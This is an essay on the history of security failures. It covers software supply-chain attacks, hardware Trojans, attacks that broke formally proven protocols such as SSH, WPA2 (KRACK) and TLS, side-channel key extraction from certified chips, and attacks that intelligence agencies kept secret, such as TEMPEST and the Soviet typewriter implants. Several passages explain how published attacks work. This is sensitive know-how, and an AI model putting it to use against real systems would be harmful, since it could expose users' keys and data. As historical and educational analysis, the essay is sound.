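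Recent attackers have concentrated on the automated services that fetch, build and publish software. In March 2025, someone altered a small component that more than 23,000 projects used in their builds on GitHub, so that it printed passwords and access keys in the build logs. Six months later, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages. It stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their other packages. Like Thompson's backdoor, the worm copied itself, but it did so through people's accounts and in code that anyone could read. In March 2026, attackers tampered with Trivy, a security scanner that many projects run as part of their builds, so that it stole credentials.

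One response is trusted publishing, which lets a build service publish a package using credentials that expire within minutes. It leaves no permanent key for a worm to steal, but an attacker who controls the build service can still publish. In July 2025 Google started OSS Rebuild, which recompiles widely used Python, JavaScript and Rust packages and compares the results with the published files. This can catch a substitution like the one at SolarWinds, even if the package's own developers never check, but not malicious code that is already in the source.

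### Trusting the hardware

Even a perfect chain of compilers runs on a chip that somebody else made. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* argues that the same approach could in principle work for hardware, but that it is much harder to test whether two chips are equal than whether two files are. Licensing terms are also a legal obstacle, because companies that license parts of a chip's design often forbid the chip's designers and manufacturers to see what is in them.

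A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues described one that alters no wires and adds no transistors. Manufacturers control how a transistor behaves by adding small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon. Changing the dopants in a few transistors can fix their output permanently at 0 or 1, while the layout looks the same under an optical microscope. The researchers showed how to do this to a random-number generator based on Intel's design. Its output would still pass standard tests of randomness, but an attacker would have to try only about four billion (2^32) possibilities instead of 2^128.

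A2, which Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan built into a working processor in 2016, uses an analogue circuit. A tiny capacitor gains a little charge each time a nearby wire switches, then loses it through leakage. Ordinary programs rarely switch that wire often enough to matter. The attacker's program switches it rapidly until the capacitor fills up, which gives the program full control of the processor. Rowhammer also does harm by rapidly repeating ordinary operations, but in A2 someone has planted the weakness deliberately. Tests that treat the chip as pure logic don't model the charge building up. According to Wheeler, a single employee at a chip factory could plant such a circuit.

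Chip inspection has improved since then. In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues photographed four chips with an electron microscope and compared them with design files that contained 40 deliberate differences. They found 37, and the three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features. This method needs a trustworthy design file and destroys the chip, so a buyer can inspect a sample but not the processor they will use. Wheeler cites an X-ray technique from 2019 that may eventually reveal a whole chip's structure without damaging it.

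## Proofs and certificates that did not cover the attack

Inspecting a chip or rebuilding a compiler can show that a product matches its design, but the design may be insecure. To check the design, engineers try to prove mathematically that it is secure, or pay an independent laboratory to attack the product and certify it. Attackers have broken systems checked in each of these ways, and the proofs usually contained no mistakes.

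### What a proof establishes

A reduction proof shows that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as solving some problem that mathematicians believe to be hard, such as factoring. It first defines "breaking" as a game. In a common game for encryption, the attacker submits two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and has to tell which it was. Guessing at random succeeds half the time, so cryptographers measure the attacker's advantage:

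Adv = |Pr[correct answer] − 1/2|.

The proof then gives a procedure that turns any attacker with a noticeable advantage into a program that solves the hard problem, so if no such program exists, no such attacker exists either.

The rules of the game define what the attacker can do. In a stronger version, the attacker may also send ciphertexts to the receiver, and the rules specify exactly what comes back. For the PIN lock, one can prove that an attacker who learns only "right" or "wrong" needs about 5,000 guesses on average. The proof is correct, but the rules leave out the time a real lock takes to respond, which an attacker can also observe.

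In formal verification, a computer checks a proof that a program or protocol meets its specification. The proof relies on assumptions in the specification and in a model of the machine or network. Protocol models usually assume that the attacker has complete control of the network but cannot read an encrypted message without its key.

### SSH and the length field

In *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme* (2002), Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre found that SSH's standard encryption was theoretically insecure. They proved that several modified versions were secure, even against attackers who submit their own ciphertexts. The IETF cited their result in an Internet standard, *The Secure Shell (SSH) Transport Layer Encryption Modes* (2006).

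Three years later, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, Albrecht, Paterson and Watson recovered plaintext from the default configuration of OpenSSH, the most common SSH program. The same technique would have worked against a straightforward implementation of one of the versions proved secure.

An SSH packet begins with an encrypted 32-bit length field. The receiver has to decrypt this field to know how much data to wait for, and it can check the packet for tampering only once all the data has arrived. To learn part of an encrypted block from earlier traffic, the attacker sends a copy of it as the start of a new packet. The server decrypts the block, treats its first 32 bits as a length, and waits. The attacker then sends random blocks until the server reports a failed check. The amount of data sent reveals the 32 bits.

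OpenSSH used a mode called CBC, which XORs each decrypted block with the ciphertext block before it. The attacker can therefore calculate the original text:

*p* = *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ ⊕ *p*′,

where *p*′ is what the server obtained, ⊕ is XOR, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the ciphertext blocks that came before the original block and before the copy. The attacker saw both on the network.

OpenSSH rejected implausible lengths, which cut the chance of recovering 32 bits to about 1 in 262,000 per attempt, and a failed attempt ended the connection. A version of the attack that recovers only 14 bits works about once in 16,000 attempts. Albrecht and colleagues saw the 14-bit version succeed against an unmodified server. They never saw the 32-bit version do so, and tested it on a server they had altered to improve the odds. If a program sends the same password over many connections, 16,400 connections are enough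 to recover 32 bits of it.

These odds would discourage many attackers, but an attacker could win the two-message game every time against the version proved secure. In the 2002 model, there was no length field, each ciphertext arrived whole, and every failure produced the same error. Albrecht and colleagues point out that even a single error message may not hide which check failed in practice, because the checks finish at different times.

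Three of the other versions from 2002 resisted the attack, although their proofs didn't cover it. In *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, Paterson and Watson (2010) proved one of them secure in a model that accounts for the length field. In 2016, *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* reported 130,980 OpenSSH servers still vulnerable to the original attack and another 20,000 vulnerable to a new one that bypassed OpenSSH's countermeasures. The paper also corrected the model again and used it to prove three more types of SSH encryption secure.

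In 2023, Fabian Bäumer, Marcus Brinkmann and Jörg Schwenk published the Terrapin attack, which affects two of those three. SSH numbers its messages but doesn't restart the count when encryption begins. An attacker can insert a harmless message into the unencrypted opening, which puts the receiver's count one ahead, and then delete the first encrypted message without causing a mismatch. The proofs had analysed only the encrypted part of the connection.

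### A Wi-Fi key installed twice

WPA2, the standard protection for Wi-Fi from the mid-2000s, had a similar failure where two of its parts met. When a phone joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages and derive a fresh session key. In 2005, researchers proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms both parties' identities. A separate proof covered the encryption that follows, provided the sender never reuses a packet number with the same key.

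*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) described KRACK, an attack on the handshake that sets up encryption keys in WPA2 Wi-Fi. When a phone joins a network, it installs the key after receiving the handshake's third message. The access point resends that message if it gets no reply, in case the first copy was lost. An attacker can block the reply, so that the phone receives the message again, reinstalls the same key, and resets its packet number to the start.

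The phone encrypts each packet by XORing it with a stream of bits that depends on the key and packet number. Suppose the stream is 1011. It turns the message 0110 into 1101, and after the reset the same stream turns 0011 into 1000. Internet traffic contains plenty of predictable text, so an attacker may know the first message. The attacker can then compute 1101 ⊕ 0110 = 1011 to recover the stream and use it to decrypt the second message.

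KRACK doesn't reveal the key or let the attacker impersonate either party during the handshake, so everything proved in 2005 remains true. But the proof didn't model when a device installs the key, so nobody had shown that the handshake met the condition the encryption proof relied on. Vanhoef found the flaw while rereading code for another paper, when he wondered what would happen if a function that installs keys ran twice.

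The main attack failed against Windows and iOS because they violated the standard by ignoring repeats of the third message, though a related attack still worked on them. Some Linux and Android devices were the most vulnerable. Their software erased the key from memory after installing it, apparently following a remark in the standard, so the second installation used an all-zero key.

Vanhoef and Frank Piessens proposed a fix for KRACK, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed both. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) presents the first model of WPA2 detailed enough to represent the attack. Earlier methods usually assumed perfect encryption, but this one lets the attacker exploit a repeated packet number. The analysis software finds KRACK when the model has no fixes, and proves that the keys stay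 secret when it includes certain later ones. Reproducing the known attack first was an important check, because a model that can't represent an attack can't show that a fix prevents it.

### TLS and the reason for an error

TLS encrypts connections to websites. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that its way of combining encryption with tamper checks was secure in CBC mode, but his analysis left out padding, the filler that brings a message up to a whole number of blocks. The following year, Serge Vaudenay showed that an attacker can recover the message if the receiver reveals whether the padding is valid.

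The attacker changes the last byte of one ciphertext block, which changes the last byte of the next block's decrypted text in a predictable way. Usually this produces invalid padding. When the receiver accepts the padding, the attacker knows what that byte has become and can work out what it was. Each byte takes about 128 attempts on average, so a 16-byte block takes roughly 2,000. Without the receiver's responses, the attacker would have to search through 2^128 possible blocks.

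Developers made the error messages identical, but in 2003 Brice Canvel and colleagues told the errors apart by timing, because servers skipped the tamper check when the padding was bad. The TLS standard then required servers to perform the check anyway. This left a small timing difference, which according to the standard was "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable".

In 2013, Nadhem AlFardan and Kenny Paterson exploited a timing leak in TLS's CBC mode in an attack called Lucky Thirteen. The tamper check processes data 64 bytes at a time, so removing a little more padding can save one step. From the same local network, an attacker needed about eight million connections to recover a block of text, and far fewer if they already knew something about the text. The TLS designers had identified the leak but misjudged its size, much as OpenSSL's developers had with timing attacks over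 a network. Cryptographers have since developed models in which a receiver can return several distinguishable errors, and TLS 1.3 dropped CBC mode.

### Quantum keys and bright light

Quantum key distribution lets two people agree on a secret key by sending single photons. Its security proof is often called unconditional because it holds no matter how much computing power the attacker has, but it still makes assumptions about the equipment.

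In the best-known scheme, the sender encodes each bit in a photon using one of two settings chosen at random, and the receiver also picks a setting at random. They keep only the bits for which their settings matched. An eavesdropper who measures each photon and sends a replacement will choose the wrong setting half the time. Half of those replacements give the receiver the wrong bit, so 25% of the kept bits are wrong, which reveals the eavesdropper.

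In 2010, Lars Lydersen and colleagues took control of the detectors in two commercial quantum key distribution systems by shining bright light into them. The light stopped the detectors from responding to single photons, so they clicked only when a pulse exceeded a certain power. The eavesdropper measured each photon and sent the receiver a bright pulse with the same setting and result. If the receiver had chosen that setting, the whole pulse hit one detector, which clicked. Otherwise the pulse split between two detectors and was too weak to trigger either. The receiver therefore recorded only bits that the eavesdropper already knew, with no extra errors.

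The proof had assumed that an outsider couldn't control the detectors. In 2012, Hoi-Kwong Lo, Marcos Curty and Bing Qi proposed a scheme that stays secure even if the eavesdropper operates the detectors. It still relies on assumptions about the light sources.

### Eighty evaluations of the same weakness

A security certificate depends on people trying to attack the product. Under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, independent laboratories make these attempts. The scheme's toughest tests, which include side-channel attacks, are for secure elements, the small chips that protect keys in passports, bank cards and login tokens.

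In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) extracted a signing key from a YubiKey 5, a popular login token, by measuring the radio emissions of its Infineon chip. Between 2010 and 2024, these chips and the vulnerable part of their software had passed about 80 evaluations at the two highest levels of vulnerability testing.

The YubiKey signs with ECDSA, a widely used signature method. For each signature it picks a secret random number *k*, called a nonce, and computes

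*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *N*,

where *d* is the private key, and everything except *d* and *k* is public. Anyone who learns *k* can solve the equation for *d*.

Infineon's software calculated *k*⁻¹ with Euclid's method of repeated division, whose running time depends on the number being inverted. Inverting 20 modulo 101, for instance, takes two divisions, and inverting 55 takes four. The software first multiplied *k* by a random mask of only 32 bits. An attacker can recover the masked number from the emissions and then try the roughly four billion possible masks.

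The attack needs a few minutes with the opened device, equipment costing about €10,000, and up to a day of computing. Roche, who spent two years on the project, still considers a YubiKey safer than no token, because it protects against phishing.

Unlike the length field in SSH, this leak belonged to a class the evaluators were supposed to look for. The reason they missed it is not public, but they may have thought the mask was sufficient. If each evaluation had an independent 10% chance of catching the flaw, the chance that all 80 would miss it would be about 1 in 4,600. Either the individual chance was much lower, or the evaluations weren't independent. Lack of independence is probably at least part of the explanation, since many of the evaluations covered the same software library on slightly different chips.

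Infineon fixed the library in 2024. In a talk the following March, Roche (2025) reported new certificates and new library versions for the later chip families, but none for the oldest, which the YubiKey 5 had used. Yubico had already switched to its own cryptographic code for new devices.

Another flaw in Infineon's certified chips, ROCA, required no measurements at all. Matúš Nemec and colleagues discovered in 2017 that Infineon's library, to save time, generated RSA primes of the form

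*p* = *k* × *M* + (65,537^*a* mod *M*),

where *M* is the product of many small primes and *k* and *a* are random. This leaves far fewer possible primes than there should be. It also marks every public key. Powers of 65,537 leave only the remainders 1 and 10 on division by 11, so the modulus *N* does too, whereas an ordinary modulus can leave any remainder from 1 to 10. Checking several small primes in this way identifies a vulnerable key almost immediately.

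Nemec and colleagues estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit key would take about 140 processor-years, which an attacker could rent for $20,000 to $40,000. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on roughly 750,000 identity cards. Devices with the flaw had held certificates since at least 2012. The researchers blamed the secrecy of the design, which kept outside experts from examining it.

### What the proof of seL4 covers

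The seL4 kernel, the core of a small operating system, has one of the most complete proofs of any software. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its 8,700 lines of C do only what the specification allows, which rules out crashes and buffer overflows in the kernel. The proof was about 200,000 lines long. Later work extended it to the compiled program on some processors, which largely removes the need to trust the compiler. Later work also showed that the kernel can keep one program from altering or reading another's data.

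The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works as described and that the startup code and some cache-management routines are correct. Rowhammer violates the hardware assumption. The proof that secrets don't leak covers information stored in the kernel but not timing. The developers state that their processor model doesn't include every channel, so the result applies only to the channels it includes. In 2014 David Cock and colleagues measured timing leaks on seL4.

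In 2019 Qian Ge and colleagues proposed a remedy called time protection. It gives each program its own part of the shared cache, clears the smaller caches and predictors when the processor switches programs, and makes every switch take the same time. On some processors, software could not clear all of this state, so the kernel alone couldn't close every leak. Nils Wistoff and colleagues then added an instruction to clear it to an open RISC-V processor. By 2023, the seL4 researchers had a formal model for proving that an operating system's time protection works, provided the hardware behaves as the model assumes.

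### The dispute over provable security

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, mathematicians who work on cryptography, have argued since 2004 that the phrase "provable security" is too strong. Some of their objections concern the proofs themselves. A proof for OAEP, a popular way of padding RSA messages, was published in 1994. Victor Shoup found a gap in it in 2001, and others repaired the proof for RSA the same year.

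A correct proof can also guarantee very little. Suppose a proof shows how to turn any 2^60-step attack into a 2^100-step solution to the hard problem, but the best known method takes only 2^80 steps. Such an attack wouldn't yield a faster solution than the one already known, so the proof doesn't rule it out, even though a well-funded attacker could carry it out.

Koblitz and Menezes also object that definitions of security omit attacks that matter in practice, such as side channels. Critics responded sharply. Oded Goldreich argued in 2006 that Koblitz and Menezes misunderstood the purpose of rigorous analysis, and that cryptography needs precise definitions to make progress. In 2011 Jean Paul Degabriele, Paterson and Watson were more conciliatory, arguing that the SSH and TLS attacks exposed gaps between theory and practice, and that researchers could use them to build better models.

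The SSH record supports both sides. The models improved after each attack, and later proofs covered behaviour that earlier ones left out. But attackers revealed the omissions, and Terrapin came after two rounds of correction. A proof is good evidence that a system resists the attacks its model can express. Its value against other attacks depends on how closely the model matches the real system.

Some security proofs treat a hash function, which condenses data into a short scrambled value, as if it were perfectly random. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov attacked a type of system that uses such a function to prove that a program ran correctly. They built a program that computes the same hash function and so predicts the challenge that the proof must answer. This let them get a false result accepted. The attacker must be able to choose the program, but the attack works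 whichever hash function the designer picks.

### Models that include leakage

Some newer proofs assume the attacker has a side channel. In 2003, Yuval Ishai, Amit Sahai and David Wagner let the attacker read a limited number of wires inside a chip, and proved that masking, which splits a secret into random shares, can still protect it. Two years later, Stefan Mangard and colleagues showed that real masked chips still leaked. Signals reach a circuit at slightly different times, so a wire can briefly depend on several shares at once. Later models include these glitches.

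Hardware-software contracts, which Marco Guarnieri and colleagues formalized in 2021, do something similar for processors. A contract states what a program's execution may reveal, such as the memory addresses it uses. For a program *p* and two starting states *s* and *s*′ that differ only in their secrets, the processor must satisfy:

if *C*(*p*, *s*) = *C*(*p*, *s*′), then *H*(*p*, *s*) = *H*(*p*, *s*′).

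A processor violates the contract if an attacker can observe more on the hardware than the contract allows to leak. If the contract allows leaks only from instructions that a program really executes, a processor vulnerable to Spectre violates it. A looser contract also allows leaks from wrongly predicted branches, so the programmer has to protect secrets there too.

Contracts let researchers search for leaks systematically. The tool Revizor runs random programs on a processor and looks for pairs of runs that should look identical under the contract but differ on the hardware. In 2025, Oleksii Oleksenko and colleagues used this approach to test the boundaries between programs, the kernel and virtual machines. After following up on their report, AMD disclosed a new group of leaks called Transient Scheduler Attacks. Random testing can find violations but can't show that none remain. Researchers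 have proved that some small open-source processors comply with a contract, but commercial processors are much larger and their designs are secret.

In 2025, Denis Mazzucato and colleagues proved that routines in Amazon's s2n-bignum library follow constant-time rules. Their proofs cover the machine code itself, so a compiler can't reintroduce a leak afterwards. Such a proof doesn't cover Hertzbleed, which works against code that follows these rules.

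In November 2025, users of libcrux, a library with formally verified cryptographic code, learned that it gave wrong results on some Arm processors. The mistake was in code that the proofs assumed to be correct, a short handwritten substitute for a processor instruction. Nadim Kobeissi reported further flaws in libcrux and a related library in 2026.

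## Attack classes that intelligence agencies knew first

Governments already knew about some of the attacks missing from designers' threat models, and kept them secret. Declassified papers and participants' recollections show how long a few of these secrets lasted. The oldest involves a cipher that had been correctly proven secure.

### Spikes on an oscilloscope

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy protected their main teletype links with one-time tape. A teletype turns each character into five bits, and the cipher machine XORs these with five random bits from a single-use paper tape. If the character is 10110 and the tape reads 01101, the ciphertext is 11011. An eavesdropper who intercepts 11011 learns nothing about the character, because every possible character would give that result with some tape, and all tapes are equally likely. For example, the character 00011 would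 give it with the tape 11000. According to Cipher Machines and Cryptology, a history website, no future technology could break this system, which is true of the cipher itself.

In 1943, a researcher at Bell Laboratories was testing the 131-B2 mixer, the device that combined the message with the tape. He noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike whenever the mixer stepped, and found that he could read the original message from the spikes. The account comes from *TEMPEST*, a 1972 article in the secret in-house journal of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that makes and breaks codes. The NSA released part of the article in 2007. *The Discovery of TEMPEST* (Schneier, 2009) names its author as Jeffrey Friedman.

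According to Crypto Museum, an online museum of cipher machines, the five relays representing a character didn't all switch at the same moment. For the character 10110, an eavesdropper might see spikes at the first, third and fourth of five moments. The proof of secrecy covers only the ciphertext, but these spikes came from the message before encryption.

Bell had sold the mixer to the military as secure, so it told the Army's Signal Corps about the tiny signals. The Corps's officers doubted that anyone could exploit them in practice. Bell's engineers then set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from a Signal Corps cipher centre. They recorded the centre's signals for an hour, and three or four hours later they produced about 75% of the text the centre had been processing.

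Bell built a shielded and filtered mixer, but it overheated, was hard to maintain and couldn't be assembled from a kit in the field. The Signal Corps rejected it and told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter, which extended only 50 feet in each direction, less than the distance at which Bell had read the traffic. After the war, people left, files disappeared and the problem was apparently forgotten. The CIA rediscovered it in 1951 with the same model of mixer, reading plaintext a quarter of a mile down the signal line.

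New rules required either a controlled zone of 200 feet in all directions or at least ten teletypes running at once to mask one another. Friedman admits that the 200-foot figure was arbitrary and was as much as most stations could manage. Every other cipher machine the agency tested also radiated. Engineers modified teletypes so that all the relays switched together and produced a single spike, but its size varied with the character, so analysts could still read it.

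They also found that the voltage on a rotor machine's power line changed with the number of rotors moving. Kocher and colleagues exploited the same kind of leak in smartcards in the 1990s, though the released text doesn't show that the agency had their statistical method. They next discovered that sound also leaked information. A sheet of paper between a keyboard and a microphone usually spoiled the recording, but ordinary acoustic tiles made the attack easier by removing echoes.

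The Soviet Union may have been working on the same problem. In 1954 it published limits on radio interference that were much stricter for teletypes than for industrial motors, although teletypes produced less interference. In 1962 an American officer in Japan found a concealed antenna near his cipher centre. Friedman treats such finds as signs of Soviet eavesdropping, but they don't show what anyone managed to read.

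Friedman wrote 29 years after the discovery, and he gives the Signal Corps' objections as hearsay. But he was writing for colleagues with security clearances, and he included the embarrassing fact that the problem had been forgotten. Joel McNamara, who had spent years compiling public information on the subject, said in *Secret History of TEMPEST* (2008) that 1943 was roughly ten years earlier than he would have expected.

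### An Egyptian cipher machine in London

The best-known acoustic case rests on weaker evidence. Peter Wright, a scientist at MI5, Britain's domestic security service, described it in his 1987 memoir *Spycatcher*. According to an online *Book Review* of the memoir, British intelligence listened as an operator at the Egyptian embassy set up the cipher machine at the start of each day, and worked out its settings from the mechanical sounds. Crypto Museum dates the operation, codenamed ENGULF, to 1956.

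Even a partial result would have helped. The M-209, a common machine by the same designer, Boris Hagelin, had six wheels with 26, 25, 23, 21, 19 and 17 positions, or about 101 million combinations. An eavesdropper who heard where the first three wheels stopped would have only 6,783 left to try. (The M-209 had other secret settings too, and the Egyptian model may have differed.)

From 1960 to 1963, MI5 and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, also read cipher traffic to and from the French embassy by picking up emanations from the cables of the embassy's cipher machine. Crypto Museum lists both operations in its biography of Wright, so it may not be an independent source.

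*To Catch A Spy* (2025), a book review published by the CIA, recounts that Margaret Thatcher's government fought to suppress the memoir from 1985 to 1991. This shows that ministers objected to a former officer publishing, but it doesn't confirm what he wrote about cipher machines. The NSA article makes the Egyptian operation more plausible, because it reports that ordinary planted microphones could make exploitable recordings of cipher machines.

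### Soviet implants in American typewriters

American agencies knew about emanations, but a related attack still surprised them. In 1983, an allied government found a Soviet implant in its own embassy's equipment and warned the United States. (Crypto Museum identifies the ally as France and the equipment as a teleprinter.) The NSA responded with a project called GUNMAN, which *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012) describes from interviews and internal records. The agency replaced the electronic equipment in the US embassy in Moscow and shipped about 11 tons of the old equipment home for inspection. On 23 July 1984, a technician X-raying an IBM typewriter found circuits hidden inside a metal bar.

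The typewriter printed with a ball covered in characters, and six metal latches turned the ball into position. Each character required a particular combination of latch movements. Soviet technicians had fitted latches with magnetic tips, and sensors in the bar detected their movement. The implant reduced each keystroke to four bits, stored up to eight keystrokes, and sent them in a short radio burst.

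Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, fewer than there are letters in the alphabet, so some characters had to share a code. NSA analysts worked out that the Soviets could resolve most of the ambiguity using probability, much as Zhuang and colleagues later did with keyboard sounds.

The search found 16 implants in Moscow and Leningrad, the earliest of which had reached Moscow in October 1976. Inspectors had examined typewriters there in 1978, after finding an unexplained antenna in a chimney, but X-rayed only the motor and power components because they expected any implant to draw power from those parts. The implants of that period ran on batteries. They transmitted in the same band as Soviet television stations, and their operators could switch them off during inspections.

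Until then, the United States had believed the Soviets used only microphones against the embassy. Many of the NSA's searchers expected to find an implant in cipher equipment, not in a machine that handled text before encryption. Maneki notes that the Soviets barred their own staff from typing classified documents on electric typewriters.

### What IBM knew about DES

The NSA's most famous secret about cipher design concerned differential cryptanalysis of DES, a cipher IBM designed around 1974. In this attack, the attacker chooses pairs of messages that differ in a particular way and studies how the difference passes through the cipher. DES mixes in key bits by XOR, which leaves differences unchanged. For example, the inputs 101100 and 011000 differ by 110100. XORing each with the key bits 010011 gives 111111 and 001011, which still differ by 110100. The attacker therefore knows the difference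 entering one of the cipher's lookup tables without knowing the key.

The tables, called S-boxes, turn six bits into four. For each S-box, 32 pairs of inputs share any given difference. If the output differences were spread evenly, each of the 16 possible ones would appear for two of those pairs. But in the first S-box, one output difference appears for eight of the 32 pairs whose inputs differ by 110100. The attacker links such biases through successive rounds to get a pattern that occurs more often than chance, and the pairs that follow it reveal key bits.

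Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains how IBM's designers limited this. Don Coppersmith was one of them. They called the method the "T attack" and chose the S-boxes to make the attacker's best repeating pattern unlikely. In that pattern, a given difference enters three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round and cancels out with probability

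7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192,

or about 1 in 234. The attack needs the pattern to last 12 rounds, six of which involve these S-boxes, so the chance for one pair is about 1 in 234^6, or 1 in 1.6 × 10^14. This is close to the number of chosen messages that Biham and Shamir later calculated for their attack on full DES. Trying every key takes up to 7.2 × 10^16 encryptions, but on the attacker's own computers. The differential attack requires the victim's machine to encrypt the attacker's messages, more than 10^15 bytes of them, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

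IBM published the cipher but not the reasons for its design. According to Coppersmith, IBM withheld the reasons after discussions with the NSA because they would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers and given up an American advantage. He doesn't say whether the NSA asked IBM to withhold them or whether it knew of the technique before IBM did. Outsiders suspected that the unexplained tables concealed a trap door.

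Bert den Boer used some of the ideas of differential cryptanalysis against a cipher other than DES in 1988, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, generalized it that July and broke an eight-round version of DES in minutes on a personal computer. In the preface to their later book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, they report that Coppersmith told them of IBM's earlier knowledge shortly before the book went to the publisher. Coppersmith's claim is better supported than most recollections, since anyone can check that the S-boxes meet the criteria he lists.

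### Linear cryptanalysis

In 1993, Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, an attack that the designers of DES had apparently not prepared for. It exploits cases where the XOR of some input bits equals the XOR of some output bits either more or less often than half the time. In DES's fifth S-box, for example, one input bit equals the XOR of all four output bits for only 12 of the 64 possible inputs. If such a relation holds across the whole cipher with probability 1/2 + ε, an attacker needs roughly 1/ε² messages to detect the bias and learn something about the key.

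Matsui's attack needs about a tenth as much text as the differential attack, and the attacker only has to know the messages, not choose them. IBM had required that no single output bit be close to a linear function of the inputs. A stronger rule covering combinations of output bits would have helped more, but Coppersmith recalls that it wasn't among the criteria. We can't tell from the published design whether the NSA didn't know about linear cryptanalysis in the mid-1970s or knew and didn't tell IBM.

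### A one-bit change to a hash standard

The NSA also designed the Secure Hash Algorithm, now called SHA-0, a hash function that NIST adopted in May 1993. It turns a message into a 160-bit value, which people can sign instead of the whole message. Finding a collision, meaning two messages with the same value, should be infeasible. Finding one by trying messages at random takes about 2^80 steps.

In April 1994, NIST announced that NSA researchers had found a flaw in their own formula, but gave no details. NIST's *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* (1994) specified the repair that July. SHA-0 expands 16 words of 32 bits into 80 words, and each new word is the XOR of four earlier ones:

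*W*_t = *W*_(t−3) ⊕ *W*_(t−8) ⊕ *W*_(t−14) ⊕ *W*_(t−16).

The revision, which became SHA-1 in 1995, shifts the result one place to the left and moves the leftmost bit to the right end. The final notice in the Federal Register (1995) said that this improved security, again without explaining how.

Chabaud and Joux gave a likely explanation in *Differential Collisions in SHA-0* in 1998. Without the shift, each of the 32 bits in a new word depends only on bits in the same position in earlier words, so an attacker can study one position at a time. Each position starts with just 16 bits, so Chabaud and Joux could check all 65,536 patterns for ways to make differences between two messages cancel out. Their theoretical attack took 2^61 steps, compared with about half a million times as many for random search. The shift mixes the positions, and their method did no better than random search against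 SHA-1.

*Collisions of SHA-0 and Reduced SHA-1* (2005) says this attack only partly explains the NSA's decision. The official notices prove that the agency knew of a flaw four years earlier, but not that it was the same flaw. Xiaoyun Wang had also found a similar attack in 1997. The case also reflects poorly on the agency because it had approved the flawed design less than a year before it announced the mistake.

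### Flame and MD5

In May 2012, researchers found Flame, spying software aimed at the Middle East. It spread by impersonating Windows Update with a forged Microsoft signature. The attackers had exploited MD5, an older hash function, using a chosen-prefix collision. They start with two different texts, *P* and *P*′, and calculate endings *S* and *S*′ so that

MD5(*P* followed by *S*) = MD5(*P*′ followed by *S*′).

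If an authority signs the first text, its signature is also valid for the second.

Marc Stevens, a cryptographer at CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, had helped develop this class of attack in published research. He first assumed that Flame used his version, which he had released in June 2009, but his forensic software showed that it used a different one. He said in a CWI statement that designing that version "required world-class cryptanalysis". In a statement reproduced in *Flame y MD5*, he said it was reasonable to assume that work on it began before June 2009. In *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Fillinger and Stevens later reconstructed more of the method from the forged certificate.

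Press reports, citing unnamed officials, attributed Flame to the United States and Israel. Whoever wrote it used a private variant of a public attack, which shows skill but not knowledge of a secret attack class. Its victims were exposed because Windows still accepted some MD5-based signatures years after researchers had shown them to be unsafe.

### How long the secrets lasted

The first date in each row below is the earliest supported by the evidence, so the real gap may be longer.

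| Attack | Known in secret | Public | Gap in years | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio emanations | Bell Laboratories and US Army, 1943 | van Eck, 1985 | 42 | good: internal NSA history, written in 1972 |
| Leaks through the power line | NSA, by about 1955 | Kocher, 1998 | about 43 | good for the leak, none for the statistical method |
| Sound of a cipher machine | Britain, 1956 | Wright's memoir, 1987 | 31 | fair: one participant's memoir |
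| Typewriter implants | Soviet Union, 1976 | US television news, 1985 | 9 | very good: the NSA has the implants |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974, with the NSA informed | Murphy, Biham and Shamir, 1990 | 16 | very good: a designer's account that fits the cipher |
| Flaw in SHA-0 | NSA, 1994 | Chabaud and Joux, 1998 | 4 | good that a flaw was known, fair that it was this one |
| Flame's MD5 variant | unknown, before May 2012 | Stevens, 2012 | unknown | very good for the variant, but the class was already public |

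The gaps in cryptanalysis shrink from 16 years to 4, and by the time of Flame the public already had the basic technique. Other signs also suggest that the agencies' lead has narrowed. Public research in cryptography barely existed in 1974, but in 2005 Wang and colleagues published an attack on SHA-1, the NSA's corrected design. When Meltdown and Spectre became public in 2018, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, Rob Joyce, said that the NSA hadn't known about them, though outsiders can't check this.

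### Secrets that nobody can count

The table includes only secrets that have come out, which makes recent gaps look shorter than they are. A discovery from 2010 can appear in 2026 only if it stayed secret for 16 years or less. If agencies had found one new attack class every ten years since 1946 and kept each secret for exactly 40 years, outsiders in 2026 would know of none found after 1986 and might conclude that the agencies had stopped finding them. The decline from 42 years to 4 is therefore weak evidence of a narrowing lead. The SHA-1 attack is better evidence, because it shows what public researchers can do regardless of what remains classified.

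The released records are also a biased sample. Coppersmith wrote partly to clear DES of suspicion, and an agency has little reason to publish a list of attacks it first read about in a journal. Some military discoveries, such as Karger and Schell's compiler trap door, were never secret for long. Thompson could read about that one in an Air Force report.

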